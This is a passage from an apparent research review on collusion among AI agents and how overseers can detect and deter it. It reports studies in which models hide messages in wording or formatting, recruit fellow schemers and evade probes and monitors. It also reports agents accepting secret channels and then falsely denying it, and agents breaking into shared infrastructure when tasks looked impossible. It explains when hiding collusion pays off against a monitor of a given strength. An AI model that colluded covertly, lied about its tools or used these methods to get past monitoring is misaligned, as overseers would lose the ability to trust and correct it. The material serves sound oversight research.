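Each term compares how likely each kind of writer is to produce the text, and the sum averages these comparisons over innocent texts. If both kinds of writer produce every text equally often, $D$ is 0 and the warden learns nothing from reading the letters. A warden who never accuses an innocent writer must miss at least a share $2^{-D}$ of the guilty ones. At $D = 0.1$ bits, he misses at least 93%. But the evidence accumulates over independent letters, so after 100 of them the total is 10 bits and the minimum share he must miss falls to about one in a thousand.

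Cachin's measure assumes that the warden knows exactly how innocent prisoners write. People who oversee AI agents have only a rough idea of what normal messages look like, and Motwani and colleagues point out that an overseer needs a fairly precise one to notice anomalies. They also note that methods with a divergence of zero already exist, so in principle no amount of reading would expose them. (The limit applies only to the text, and Rose and colleagues look for collusion in the agents' internal activity instead.)

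### How much an ordinary text can carry

If a report has 20 sentences and each has four equally natural wordings, the choice of wording can carry 2 bits per sentence, or 40 bits in all, enough to pick out one of about 1.1 trillion messages. Collusion may need only one bit, for example to tell a reviewer whether to pass a colleague's faulty work.

The wordings must be equally natural for the hidden message to go unnoticed. If innocent writers choose one wording 70% of the time and each of the other three 10%, a sender who uses all four equally often adds about 0.64 bits of divergence per sentence, or nearly 13 over the whole report. A sender who matched the natural frequencies would add no divergence but could send at most about 27 bits in the report.

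If a third party rewords every sentence of a report before delivering it, the original wording can no longer carry a hidden message, but the meaning still can. For example, if the report lists four jobs whose order makes no difference to the work, there are 24 possible orders. The choice of order can carry about 4.6 bits, and a faithful rewording preserves it. Motwani and colleagues prove that the capacity left after ideal rewording is at most the entropy of the meaning, a measure of how unpredictable the content is.

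An overseer could also shuffle the jobs, but would have to know that their order is arbitrary. If the order depends on events that only the agents can see, shuffling would disrupt honest work.

### Jargon and unread messages

An overseer can fail to understand agents' messages even when the agents aren't using steganography. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) distinguishes text that hides its content behind an innocent topic from text that is illegible but not disguised. Compressed jargon is the second kind. Agents that work together for a long time may shorten their messages until an outsider can't follow them, but the outsider can still see that the messages need explaining.

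Agents may also write in plain words where nobody is reading closely. The July 2026 message board combined jargon with open messages that OpenAI was not reading closely, so it is poor evidence that agents will hide messages in ordinary text. An overseer can start reading the open messages and ask for explanations of the jargon, but a hidden message gives no sign that it needs explaining.

### When hiding pays

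Motwani and colleagues explain the incentive to hide collusion by splitting an agent's objective into two parts, $J = g + h$, where $g$ rewards the main goal and $h$ rewards following the rules. Hidden collusion earns the same $g$ as open collusion and the same $h$ as honest behaviour. Suppose honest work earns 10 points, collusion adds 3, and an overseer deducts 5 for collusion it sees. Open collusion then earns 8 points and hidden collusion earns 13.

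They conclude that open collusion always comes last, but this is true only if the penalty is larger than the gain. With a penalty of 2, open collusion would earn 11 and still beat honest work. Hidden collusion comes first in both cases. Without a penalty, hiding would earn agents nothing extra, so they would have no reason to make the effort.

In practice, hiding sometimes fails. If the overseer catches hidden collusion with probability $d$, colluding earns $13 - 5d$ on average, which beats honest work when $d < 0.6$. In general, a gain of $G$ and a penalty of $P$ make hiding worthwhile when $d < G/P$. A larger penalty therefore lets a weaker monitor deter agents, but it also increases what an agent gains by becoming harder to catch. During training, the penalty discourages only the messages that the monitor detects, and undetected messages keep their reward.

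Sender and receiver also need a shared scheme, and they can't discuss one in front of the overseer. Motwani and colleagues tested whether two copies of GPT-4 could settle on one without communicating. The copies chose the same simple scheme about 56% of the time, and the same complex one about 16%. When a pair had to coordinate by altering ordinary text in front of an overseer, it succeeded undetected about 26% of the time.

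In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave GPT-4 inside information about a company and told it to keep this secret. GPT-4 refused to use the information in advice to a user until the researchers supplied knowledge that the user also had and that GPT-4 believed the overseer lacked. It then passed on the inside information covertly. This shows how much a shared convention can matter, but the researchers had provided this one.

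Motwani and colleagues tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and concluded that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the models of the time. Those models are now several generations old. Performance in the tests rose with model size, sometimes abruptly, so the GPT-4 rates are a poor guide to what agents can do in 2026.

### What training has produced

Training can create the convention that a sender and receiver need to hide messages in ordinary text. If a sender happens to phrase something in a way that helps the receiver, and both earn a reward, the training algorithm can reinforce both the phrasing and the receiver's response. When copies of one model play both roles, a single update trains the model to send and to respond.

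Mathew and colleagues (2024) showed in *Hidden in Plain Text* that a badly specified reward can lead models to hide messages without anyone intending it. They used two methods, one that adjusted the model's weights and one that improved the model only through feedback in its prompt. Neither monitoring the messages nor rewording them fully prevented the hidden communication. Schulz and colleagues cite this work as evidence that hidden messaging emerges under reinforcement learning against a monitor, a pressure that also occurs in real training.

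A single model can develop a code for its own use. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues trained a small 3-billion-parameter model to follow a series of coin flips and report the final side (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, 2025). The model earned a reward for the right answer and lost some of it if its written reasoning named the sides of the coin. In successful runs, it replaced the two names with arbitrary letters and went on reasoning as before.

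The model relied on the letters to reach its answers. It normally answered 98% of the questions correctly, but when the researchers began its reasoning with a fixed letter, regardless of the coin's state, accuracy fell to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In another task, the model learned to replace characters' names, and then also replaced names it had never been penalised for using. Penalising a few harmless words could therefore teach a model to replace other words too.

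Skaf and colleagues call this code steganographic because it got past their monitor, a program that searched for banned words. Schulz and colleagues object that a reader could still follow the reasoning. Both descriptions are defensible, since whether a message is hidden depends on the monitor, but the experiment gives little reason to think that the same code would fool a person or a capable language model.

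Schulz and colleagues used a stronger monitor and newer models. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from 2026, to encode a series of values in the formatting of its answer to an unrelated mathematics question. The model's reward was the share of values that a program could recover, reduced in proportion to how suspicious GPT-5-mini rated the answer. When the prompt supplied the values, the model learned to hide them almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. When the model had to calculate each value from the one before, the program could recover only 69% of them by step 760, compared with 50% for guessing. The model got the first value right but was near chance from the third onwards.

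They then trained six models on finished examples, which removed the need for trial and error. In one version, the hidden task was to keep a running total of nine numbers and record the remainder after division by 3. The table shows how many training steps each model took to reach 95% accuracy.

| Model | Hiding values it was given | Hiding values it had to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 |
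| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 |

Schulz and colleagues suspect that hidden calculation is hard because the model has to read its last hidden value, work out the next, hide it and continue the visible answer all at once. Hiding the calculation was much easier when the visible task was to try several ways of packing a knapsack. It hardly matters which packings a model tries, so it could use those choices to record its calculation. GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to do this without any training. It answered the hidden question correctly 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer at once. A large Qwen model learned to do the same in 30 training steps, although the researchers rewarded only its final answer.

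These results are more reassuring about a lone model than about a colluding pair. A pair that already knows what it wants to say only needs to pass on a message, which models learn to do quickly. It would help somewhat if the overseer also read each agent's private reasoning, because the agents would then have to disguise their planning as well. The coin-flip experiment suggests that penalising the content of that reasoning would weaken this safeguard.

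The training runs also made hiding easier than it would be in practice. The researchers told the models what to do and, in most runs, how to do it. When they let the Qwen model design its own scheme, it again learned quickly to hide values it was given, but the copy that decoded the text received a description of the scheme. These experiments confirm that hidden messaging is easy to train in 2026 models, but they do not test whether two agents would start it or agree on a convention by themselves.

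### Finding a willing partner in public

The prisoners know each other, but an agent that wants to collude may not know which others would join and which would report it. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) studied this earlier step in *Who Else Is In?*. They placed three, five or seven agents in a simulated company chat to discuss a payments project for up to 15 rounds. Two of the agents were schemers, and each had one chance to name the other privately. The schemers knew only that any number of the other agents, including none, might share their role. The ordinary agents were told to do their work and flag anything suspicious.

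Some schemers also received advice to signal vaguely, in ways that would pass as normal work. The table gives the share of 30 trials in which the two schemers named each other.

| | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no advice | 70% | 43% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with advice | 93% | 57% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no advice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with advice | 90% | 83% | 60% |
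| GPT-5.1, no advice | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1, with advice | 43% | 13% | 3% |
| Both guessing at random | 25% | 6% | 3% |

Claude could do the task but did not attempt it unprompted. Its private notes show that it often held back to avoid detection, while GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other schemer to act. Gemini's schemers devised their own approach of dropping cues into the project discussion and treating another agent's response to a cue as evidence that they had found their partner. No ordinary agent flagged anyone in any of the trials.

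Monitors did little better. Kaushik and colleagues set each one to raise a false alarm on 5% of ordinary agents. Across nine combinations of monitor and model, the monitors caught between 17% and 45% of the successful pairs that had received no advice, and only 27% to 54% when told what kind of signals to look for. By the earlier formula, a penalty would have to be about two to six times the gain to deter agents if monitors didn't have that hint. In a channel with five ordinary agents, a monitor would also wrongly accuse at least one in about 23% of conversations, if its errors were independent.

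Advice made Gemini's signals easier to catch. A Gemini monitor that read the whole conversation afterwards caught 82% of the advised pairs but only 22% of the pairs without advice. A developer who tests a monitor on agents coached to collude may therefore overestimate how well it would catch agents that worked out how to collude on their own.

In this experiment, the schemers only had to identify each other and never did anything harmful. A second game, adapted from research on human speech, gave them something to gain. A sender and an accomplice start with 40 points each and can take points from a victim. If both take, each ends with 80, but if only one takes, that player ends with 30. An observer reads the sender's message and can deduct up to 35 points from the sender.

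The payoffs help explain why a hint is enough. If the accomplice thinks the sender will take with probability $q$, taking is worth $80q + 30(1-q)$, which exceeds 40 when $q > 0.2$. An observer may want much stronger evidence before imposing a heavy fine. Kaushik and colleagues call a message useful if its strength as evidence, $E$, satisfies $\theta_C \le E < \theta_D$, where $\theta_C$ is the level that convinces the accomplice and $\theta_D$ is the level at which the observer punishes.

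Depending on the model, the observers recognised the vague message as an attempt to collude in 81–99% of their written explanations, and observers that held back cited its deniability. In steganography, by contrast, the warden doesn't know that there is a message, so a better reader would help by exposing it. An overseer that already understands a hint needs a policy for acting on weak evidence.

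The models seldom wrote good hints at the first attempt. None of Gemini's senders that intended to take wrote one, and Claude's did so in only nine of 50 trials. The researchers then gave the sender 50 rounds of feedback within a single conversation and told it to find wording that drew a low fine but still recruited the accomplice, without suggesting that it be vague. Claude and Gemini learned to write less direct messages and earned more, whereas GPT-5.1 gained little.

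### Accepting a secret channel

Agents do not need to invent a code if they are offered a private channel. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, whose apple-collecting game showed how colluders can harm their rivals, also tested whether agents would accept such an offer. In its other game, *Liar's Bar*, four players take turns putting down cards and claiming what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. The researchers offered one player either a private channel to a partner or secret hints for the pair. They described both tools as secret and unfair to the other players, and the chosen partner also had to agree.

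Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. But when the offer no longer described the tools as unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Raising ethical concerns cut acceptance to 16% or less among the larger models.

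Whether acceptance amounts to collusion is debatable, because the game's designer made the offer and a player might reasonably take it as permission. In a variant that left the designer out, eight of the ten models that had accepted the channel still did so at least 96% of the time, while GPT-4.1 fell to 52% and the small Qwen2.5-7B to zero. Permission seems to have affected those two models, but it does not explain most of the acceptances.

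A single unwilling agent could block many alliances. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the channel, but only 30% of its offers led to an alliance because it usually chose Claude as its partner and Claude refused. Under the game's rules it couldn't then ask another agent, though an agent outside the game could.

The researchers let only small, older models continue playing with the tools. With a private channel, the colluders' rate of challenging other players' claims fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score tripled. About three quarters of their messages contained agreements not to challenge each other. Like the reviewers who approve work without the log, these players gained by not challenging each other, but they explicitly agreed to do so.

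The researchers then repeated the offers with four models from 2026, making each type of offer 50 times.

| Model | Unfair channel | Unfair hints | Neutral channel | Neutral hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models refused offers described as unfair more often than most of the older models did, but they accepted nearly all offers described neutrally. The acceptance rates for neutral offers matter more, because an attacker has no reason to describe a tool as unfair. Telling the agents that an evaluator could inspect their decision reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance of unfair hints from 68% to 36%, but both OpenAI models still accepted every neutral offer.

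Some agents later denied accepting the tools. After an agent had accepted a neutral offer, the researchers asked it to state publicly whether it had done so. In 72 of 456 reports about the secret tools, the agent said no, and in 65 of those 72 cases it chose to keep the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the observer could see the public report but not the record. Under those conditions Claude Sonnet 5 denied accepting the secret tools every time, though it also denied accepting most of the fair tools offered for comparison. The two OpenAI models denied accepting secret tools but not fair ones, and Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting either kind.

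AE Studio's coding agents, by contrast, all admitted giving up their token when asked. The difference may come from the models, the question or the competitive setting. An overseer who questions agents about a secret channel should therefore have a record to check their answers against.

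## How can collusion be told apart from teamwork, copying and shared habits?

An overseer who suspects collusion needs to know how the same agents behave when they can't coordinate. Agents may act alike because they are working together, or because they run on the same model, learned from the same data or each found the sensible response to a task. Automated detectors do well on collusion staged by researchers, but much worse on the small amount of unstaged collusion they have been tested on.

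### Two agents that agree too often

Suppose two agents each get 80% right on a test of four-option questions, and the overseer finds that they give the same answer on 90% of the questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%. They would pick the same wrong option in a third of that 4%, so they should agree on about 65% of the test.

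Two copies of one model could give the same answer to 90% of the questions on a four-option test without any contact. Suppose the model always gets three quarters of the questions right. On the hard quarter, each copy independently picks the right option 20% of the time, one tempting wrong option 75% of the time, and each of the other two 2.5% of the time. Each copy then scores 80%, and the two agree on every easy question and about 60% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. Two models with the same score would agree on about 65% of questions if their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Finding the same questions hard would by itself raise that to 81%, and favoring the same wrong option accounts for the rest.

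If two agents agree on 90% of a test's questions, the overseer should compare them with copies of the same model that took the test in isolation. If the isolated copies agree on 89%, the pair's 90% is not evidence of collusion. If they agree on 75%, shared habits probably don't explain the extra agreement. The test also has to be long enough to measure such differences, because on 100 questions an observed 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The isolated copies need the same instructions, tools and reading material as the pair, since two agents that rely on the same mistaken web page will repeat its mistake even if they run on different models.

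An overseer who can't rerun the agents can compare pairs of agents that ran together with pairs drawn from separate runs. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar check that shuffles the agents' identities to see whether a suspicious pattern disappears. This check is one of several signals in a detector for organisations that can't inspect each other's models and must rely on messages, tool calls and timing. But the abstract describes its results as "placeholder results pending measurement", so there is no evidence yet that the detector works.

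Unusually high agreement could also mean that one agent copied from another without the other's knowledge, as DeepMind's agents could copy false proofs from their library. An overseer could plant a distinctive wrong answer in one agent's work, see whether it turns up in the other's, and then swap the roles. If answers travel in only one direction, copying is a likely explanation, though one agent might also be giving the other its answers without getting any in return.

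### Changing one thing at a time

Experiments that change the agents' situation are more informative than observing their behaviour. The table gives four of them.

| Change | If the behaviour stops | If the behaviour continues |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the agents | It depended on contact | Each agent does it alone, or they are following an earlier agreement |
| Block one channel | It needed that channel | The agents have another channel or need none |
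| Replace a partner | It depended on that partner | The agent does it with anyone, or the newcomer has the same habits |
| Correct a flaw in the grader | The agents were exploiting the flaw | They are acting from habit, or their work was honest |

Earlier experiments have produced both possible results on the third test. Pricing programs lost most of their extra profit with unfamiliar partners, but untrained reviewers in *PROVE* behaved much the same with partners that did not reciprocate. The forced price cut is a related test that changes what a partner does instead of who it is.

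Blocking a channel stops honest teamwork as well as collusion, so the overseer also has to check how well the agents achieve the intended goal with and without it. Suppose a team of coding agents passes 90% of its tests with a private channel and 70% without it. If careful reviewers find the programs equally good in both cases, the channel was helping the agents pass the tests without improving their code.

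Rose and colleagues would ideally call an act collusive only if it disappears when a message is removed. They could run that test in their simulated committees but have left it for later work. They mention a weaker alternative, checking whether earlier messages help predict later harmful acts. This could mislead an overseer when the messages and the acts have a common cause. For example, an unsolvable task might lead an agent to ask others for help and then to cheat on its own.

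An overseer can also compare the group's score with the best score that honest work could achieve. A group that scores higher must be cheating, as when an agent passes a task that has no solution, but its members may be cheating independently. A lower score may mean that the group is incompetent or that some members are gaining at the others' expense.

### What a private channel changed

Nakamura and colleagues built COLOSSEUM to measure such gains. Its agents divide up software jobs, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings. The researchers can calculate the reward from any combination of choices, so they can find the best joint result, in some cases by trying every combination. They then measure how far the group falls short of that result, which they call regret.

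They also calculate a regret for each agent. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s choice, $x_{-i}$ the others' choices and $r_i$ the reward credited to the agent, its regret is

$$\delta_i = \max_{x_i'} r_i(x_i', x_{-i}) - r_i(x_i, x_{-i}),$$

which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. The coalition's advantage is the outsiders' average regret minus its members' average regret. If two suspects each fall 1 point short of their best option and the others fall 4 points short on average, the suspects' advantage is 3.

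In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They compared each run with one that had the same problem and instructions but no private channel. They tested 19 models this way, and a language model rated how collusive the conversations were on a scale from 0 to 5.

The private channel raised the conversation rating by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no gain. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. The researchers call this pattern "collusion on paper", and their detailed statistics support that description better than the abstract's claim that most models show a propensity to collude. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its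 own joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models.

GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. Over 50 problems, the channel increased its pairs' advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers picked this model for the longer test because it showed a large effect in the first test, so the estimate is probably too high.

Some agents seem to talk about collusion without acting on it because they coordinate badly. Pairs of Kimi-K2 agents told to collude gained no significant advantage even when they could choose first, although better options were available.

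Even a clear advantage would not prove collusion, because two agents that use a private channel for teamwork, such as making sure they pick different jobs, will also do better than the rest. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel. Giving the pair a second channel that everyone can read would help separate the two.

### Reading the agents' activations

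If agents can hide their plans from a reader, a monitor might still find signs of those plans in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Rose and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, and tested them on the NARCBench benchmark.

In its main part, four agents on a committee discuss a decision and vote between two options. The 50 scenarios come from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. Each scenario has an honest run and a run in which some agents, usually two, have a private channel for planning and secret instructions to push the group towards a particular option. The probe gives each agent a suspicion score. The monitor combines the scores, for instance by taking the highest, or by subtracting the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two.

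The researchers trained the probes on committees and then tested them on other tasks, using four open-weight models. They report the results mainly as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Committees in fields left out of training | AUROC of 1.00 on every model |
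| Blackjack players who signal the card count in table talk | Best method 0.99 to 1.00 on every model |
| Six new kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or slanting the news | Best method catches 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Peer-checking game with no instruction to collude | 0.49 to 0.73, depending on the method |

The blackjack result is the strongest argument for probes. A Claude Sonnet model that read the table talk caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data. The 38% figure is less precise than it looks because the new tasks include only 36 honest runs. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on those runs could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 8%.

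A more basic problem is that every colluder in NARCBench had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. They used Rose and colleagues' method to train a probe on committees of Qwen3-14B agents, and the probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Their reconstruction of a second published detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers.

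They then trained another probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly and caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. But when they removed the instruction from the model's input, the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. This may be partly because the probe had not been trained on such inputs, but a probe trained differently was less affected by the same change.

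To train that probe, the researchers gave all the agents the same prompt and let each decide whether to join the scheme. The probe learned to distinguish agents that joined from those that refused, and it could still do so with an AUROC of 0.73 when the instruction was removed. This suggests that the activations contain some trace of the agent's decision. But when used as a monitor, the best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private, so it was weakest at distinguishing collusion from teamwork.

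Mohsin and Rahman also criticise NARCBench for scoring committees after the vote. In their own data, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option reached an AUROC of 0.99. Before the vote, the rule had no votes to check, so it detected no collusion. Monitors that read the discussion were also at a disadvantage, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the option in public. Most of those attempts failed, but an overseer would still want to know about them.

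### How many alarms would be right

If collusion is rare, most alarms will be false even with a fairly accurate detector. Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 runs, 10 of which involve collusion. A detector that catches 38% of colluding runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag about 4 colluding runs and 100 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 27 is right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs involve collusion, the detector catches a share $r$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of the honest runs, the share of alarms that are right is

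$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The result depends heavily on $f$, which can rise when a detector is applied to a new task. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe between committee votes and code review, a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced a false-alarm rate of 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. The table shows the share of alarms that would be correct if a detector caught 38% of colluding runs.

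| Runs that involve collusion | With 1% false alarms | With 4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 1% |
| 1% | 28% | 9% |
| 10% | 81% | 51% |

Nobody knows which row applies. Collusion is presumably much more common when agents have impossible tasks and can contact each other, as in July, than in everyday use.

An operator can improve these odds by following up each alarm with one of the experiments above. Suppose that rerunning the flagged cases with the channel blocked confirms 80% of the real cases and 5% of the innocent ones. In the first example, about 3 colluding runs and 5 honest ones would remain, so 38% of the confirmed alarms would be right instead of 4%. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated.

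Rose and colleagues recommend accumulating evidence over many interactions, though they have not tested this at scale. After each observation, the monitor multiplies a running total $W$, which starts at 1, by how much likelier that observation is under collusion than under honesty. It raises an alarm when $W$ reaches $1/\alpha$, or 100 if $\alpha$ is 1%. If the agents are honest, then

$$P\left(\max_t W_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha,$$

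so the chance of ever accusing them falsely is at most 1%, however long the monitor watches.

This guarantee depends on the monitor knowing how honest agents behave. Suppose a monitor expects honest agents to agree on 65% of the test questions in the earlier example and colluding agents to agree on 90%. Each agreement multiplies $W$ by 1.38 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.29. Two isolated copies that agree on 90% of the questions out of habit would push $W$ past 100 after about 28 questions on average. Further questions would tend to raise $W$ even more, making the monitor more confident in a false accusation.

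### Staged and unstaged collusion

Researchers usually stage collusion so that they know which agents colluded. But a detector trained on staged collusion may learn to recognise the staging. Similarly, in Kaushik and colleagues' experiment, coaching made colluding pairs easier for one monitor to catch.

Rose and colleagues tested their five methods on collusion that nobody had requested, using the peer-checking game in which agents approve work without the complete log. Three methods did no better than guessing, and the other two reached AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.73. Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than guessing on this game.

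Flaws in the probes may not fully explain this. Rose and colleagues counted a round as collusive if even one agent accepted work it could not verify, and an agent can do that without coordinating with anyone. They acknowledge that some agents may simply have shown poor judgement. A probe meant to detect secret agreements should not flag those rounds.

The two studies also disagree about how openly the agents collude in this game. Rose and colleagues, using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge, found that agents stated collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds. Mohsin and Rahman found that a simple word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89, which they attribute to the agents discussing the collusion openly. The studies used different sets of runs, and Rose and colleagues applied their judge to the agents' verdicts and reflections, not to the messages they exchanged. An overseer should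 at least try reading the messages before turning to activations.

Mohsin and Rahman came closer to unstaged collusion by training the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed. The trained agents then voted for the colluders' option about 96% of the time, although no prompt mentioned collusion. The probe that had relied heavily on the instruction distinguished them from agents trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. This result is encouraging for detecting goals that a model has picked up in training, but the colluders' replies came from agents that had been told to collude, so the probe may have detected traces of those replies.

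Agents may also try to evade a monitor. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, the share of collusion attempts the monitor caught fell from 87% to 71%. It fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to avoid detection. Resetting the monitor's threshold recovered much of the loss. They did not train agents to evade the monitor, which would be a harder test.

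A better benchmark would let agents learn to collude from their scores, without being told to. Researchers could train two groups of the same model on the same tasks with the same flawed grader, but allow only one group to communicate. Both groups might learn to exploit the flaw, but a good detector would flag only agents that coordinated to do so.

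## Which changes to scoring and training reduce collusion?

Designers can make collusion less rewarding, remove the opportunity for it, change what the score rewards, or change the agents themselves. Fixing whatever made cheating attractive has worked best so far. Telling agents not to collude does much less, and penalties have worked in some experiments and failed in others. Most remedies also make a test less informative or the agents less useful.

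### Broken tasks and a way to stop

Many of the July agents turned against their grader after concluding that their tasks were impossible. Removing such tasks is the obvious remedy, but designers first have to identify them. OpenAI's list of 198 tasks that no model had solved is an unreliable guide because some may just be hard, and dropping those would remove the problems that best reveal new abilities. The list also seems too short. If ExploitGym's creators are right that at least 30% of the programs can't be exploited as intended, about 270 of the 898 tasks are impossible. The list would then miss around 70 of them, presumably because some model passed them by a forbidden route. Designers could insist on a worked solution for every task, but that would limit the test to problems somebody has already solved.

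Broken tasks also turn up in training. In May, OpenAI gave an agent with no internet access a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. The agent responded by trying to break into the software store. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, and says such faults are hard to eliminate in training runs as large as its own.

Some broken tasks will go undetected, so agents need an acceptable way to stop. Suppose an agent thinks its task is 80% likely to be impossible, and that it has an even chance of solving it otherwise. Its chance of passing honestly is then 10%. If stopping earns nothing, the agent has a strong incentive to keep looking for another way to pass. If correctly reporting an impossible task earns half a pass and a wrong report earns nothing, the agent can expect 0.4 of a pass from stopping. An agent that thinks its task is only 10% likely to be impossible would expect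 0.05 from stopping, so it has little reason to give up early.

Stopping for a score of 0.4 is still worse than using a cheat that works 90% of the time, so the option to stop will mainly attract agents that haven't found a cheat yet. The designers also have to know which claims of impossibility are correct. If they gave half credit for every such claim, any agent with less than an even chance of passing would stop. They could instead mix in some tasks that they already know to be possible or impossible, without identifying them to the agents, and score the claims only on those.

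### Answers that do not transfer

The wiki agents could copy answers because many of them had identical questions. Giving each agent a different version of a task makes one agent's discovery less useful to the others. In the earlier example, an experiment on the grader could help 200 agents, so it was worth running for an agent that valued each of their passes 1/320 as much as its own. If the resulting cheat worked on only 5% of their tasks, it would help ten agents, and the agent would have to value each of their passes 1/16 as much as its own for the experiment to be worth running.

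Giving agents different versions of a task doesn't stop them from sharing a method. The July agents' method of calculating flags worked across many tasks. An unpredictable flag for each run would have made that method useless.

Variation can distort training with GRPO, which compares several runs on one question. If the runs received different versions, GRPO would reinforce whatever the agent did on the easiest one. In an evaluation, scores from different versions are harder to compare.

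### Why isolated agents still met

An agent can send a message whenever it can change something that another agent can see. Ordinary shared infrastructure gives agents many ways to do this. METR notes that the permissions an agent needed to install software were enough to post on the July message board.

In OpenAI's first repair, on 5 and 6 July, staff withdrew a login that many runs had shared, blocked the weaknesses that had let agents take control of the store, and restricted the requests agents could make. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages. METR also found agents exchanging files through outside services.

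A stricter design would give each run its own fixed copy of the software it might need, so that nothing one agent fetched could alter what another saw. But an agent that needed something the designers hadn't foreseen would be stuck, as the agent with the spreadsheet task was. Tighter isolation can therefore create the impossible tasks that lead agents to cheat, so designers should check that each task is still solvable.

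Isolation also prevents useful teamwork. Agents that build one program together have to know who is changing what, or they will duplicate or break each other's work. An operator can let each team communicate through an official, recorded channel while keeping the teams apart. If 200 agents work in teams of five, a way of cheating can spread from one agent to only four others instead of 199, although the five can still collude.

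Operators can also clear agents' memories or replace some of the agents. In *Sticky Collusion*, wiping both agents' memories and stopping the reward ended collusion in every saved pair. Replacing one agent while the reward continued was much less effective. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. Tirole's theory recommends rotating staff in human organisations, but rotating agents may therefore do little unless the operator replaces them all at once.

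### Which scoring makes reporting cheap?

Suppose four agents each have a 10% chance of passing honestly and a 90% chance of passing with a cheat, and that a report disables the cheat for everyone. The table shows how reporting changes the reporter's expected score, before any reward for reporting.

| Scoring | All four use the cheat | Only the other three use it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint (the group average) | −0.8 | −0.6 |
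| Separate | −0.8 | 0 |
| Relative (distance from the group average) | 0 | +0.6 |

Joint scoring gives even an honest agent a reason to keep quiet about cheating, because its score includes what the cheaters earn. Under relative scoring, an honest agent gains by exposing rivals that cheat. DeepMind's provers had a similar interest in stopping the agents that were taking their problems. But relative scoring would also reward an agent for accusing honest rivals or sabotaging their work, and agents may agree to all put in less effort.

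Separate scoring is the best default for testing what agents can do individually, because an honest agent's score doesn't fall when it reports a cheat or rise when it harms the others. When agents have to work as a team, designers may need a joint score to encourage them to help each other. If designers use one, they should rely on a reviewer whose score doesn't depend on the team's success.

### Paying for reports

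An agent that uses the cheat under separate scoring has a 90% chance of passing if it keeps quiet and a 10% chance if it reports. A reward of $R$ passes makes reporting worthwhile only if $0.1 + R > 0.9$, or $R > 0.8$. The reward must also exceed anything the other agents can offer for silence. They can't hand over part of a pass, but they can offer help with later tasks. If they could supply an equally good cheat for every future task, silence would be worth $0.8/(1-\delta)$, which is 8 passes when $\delta = 0.9$.

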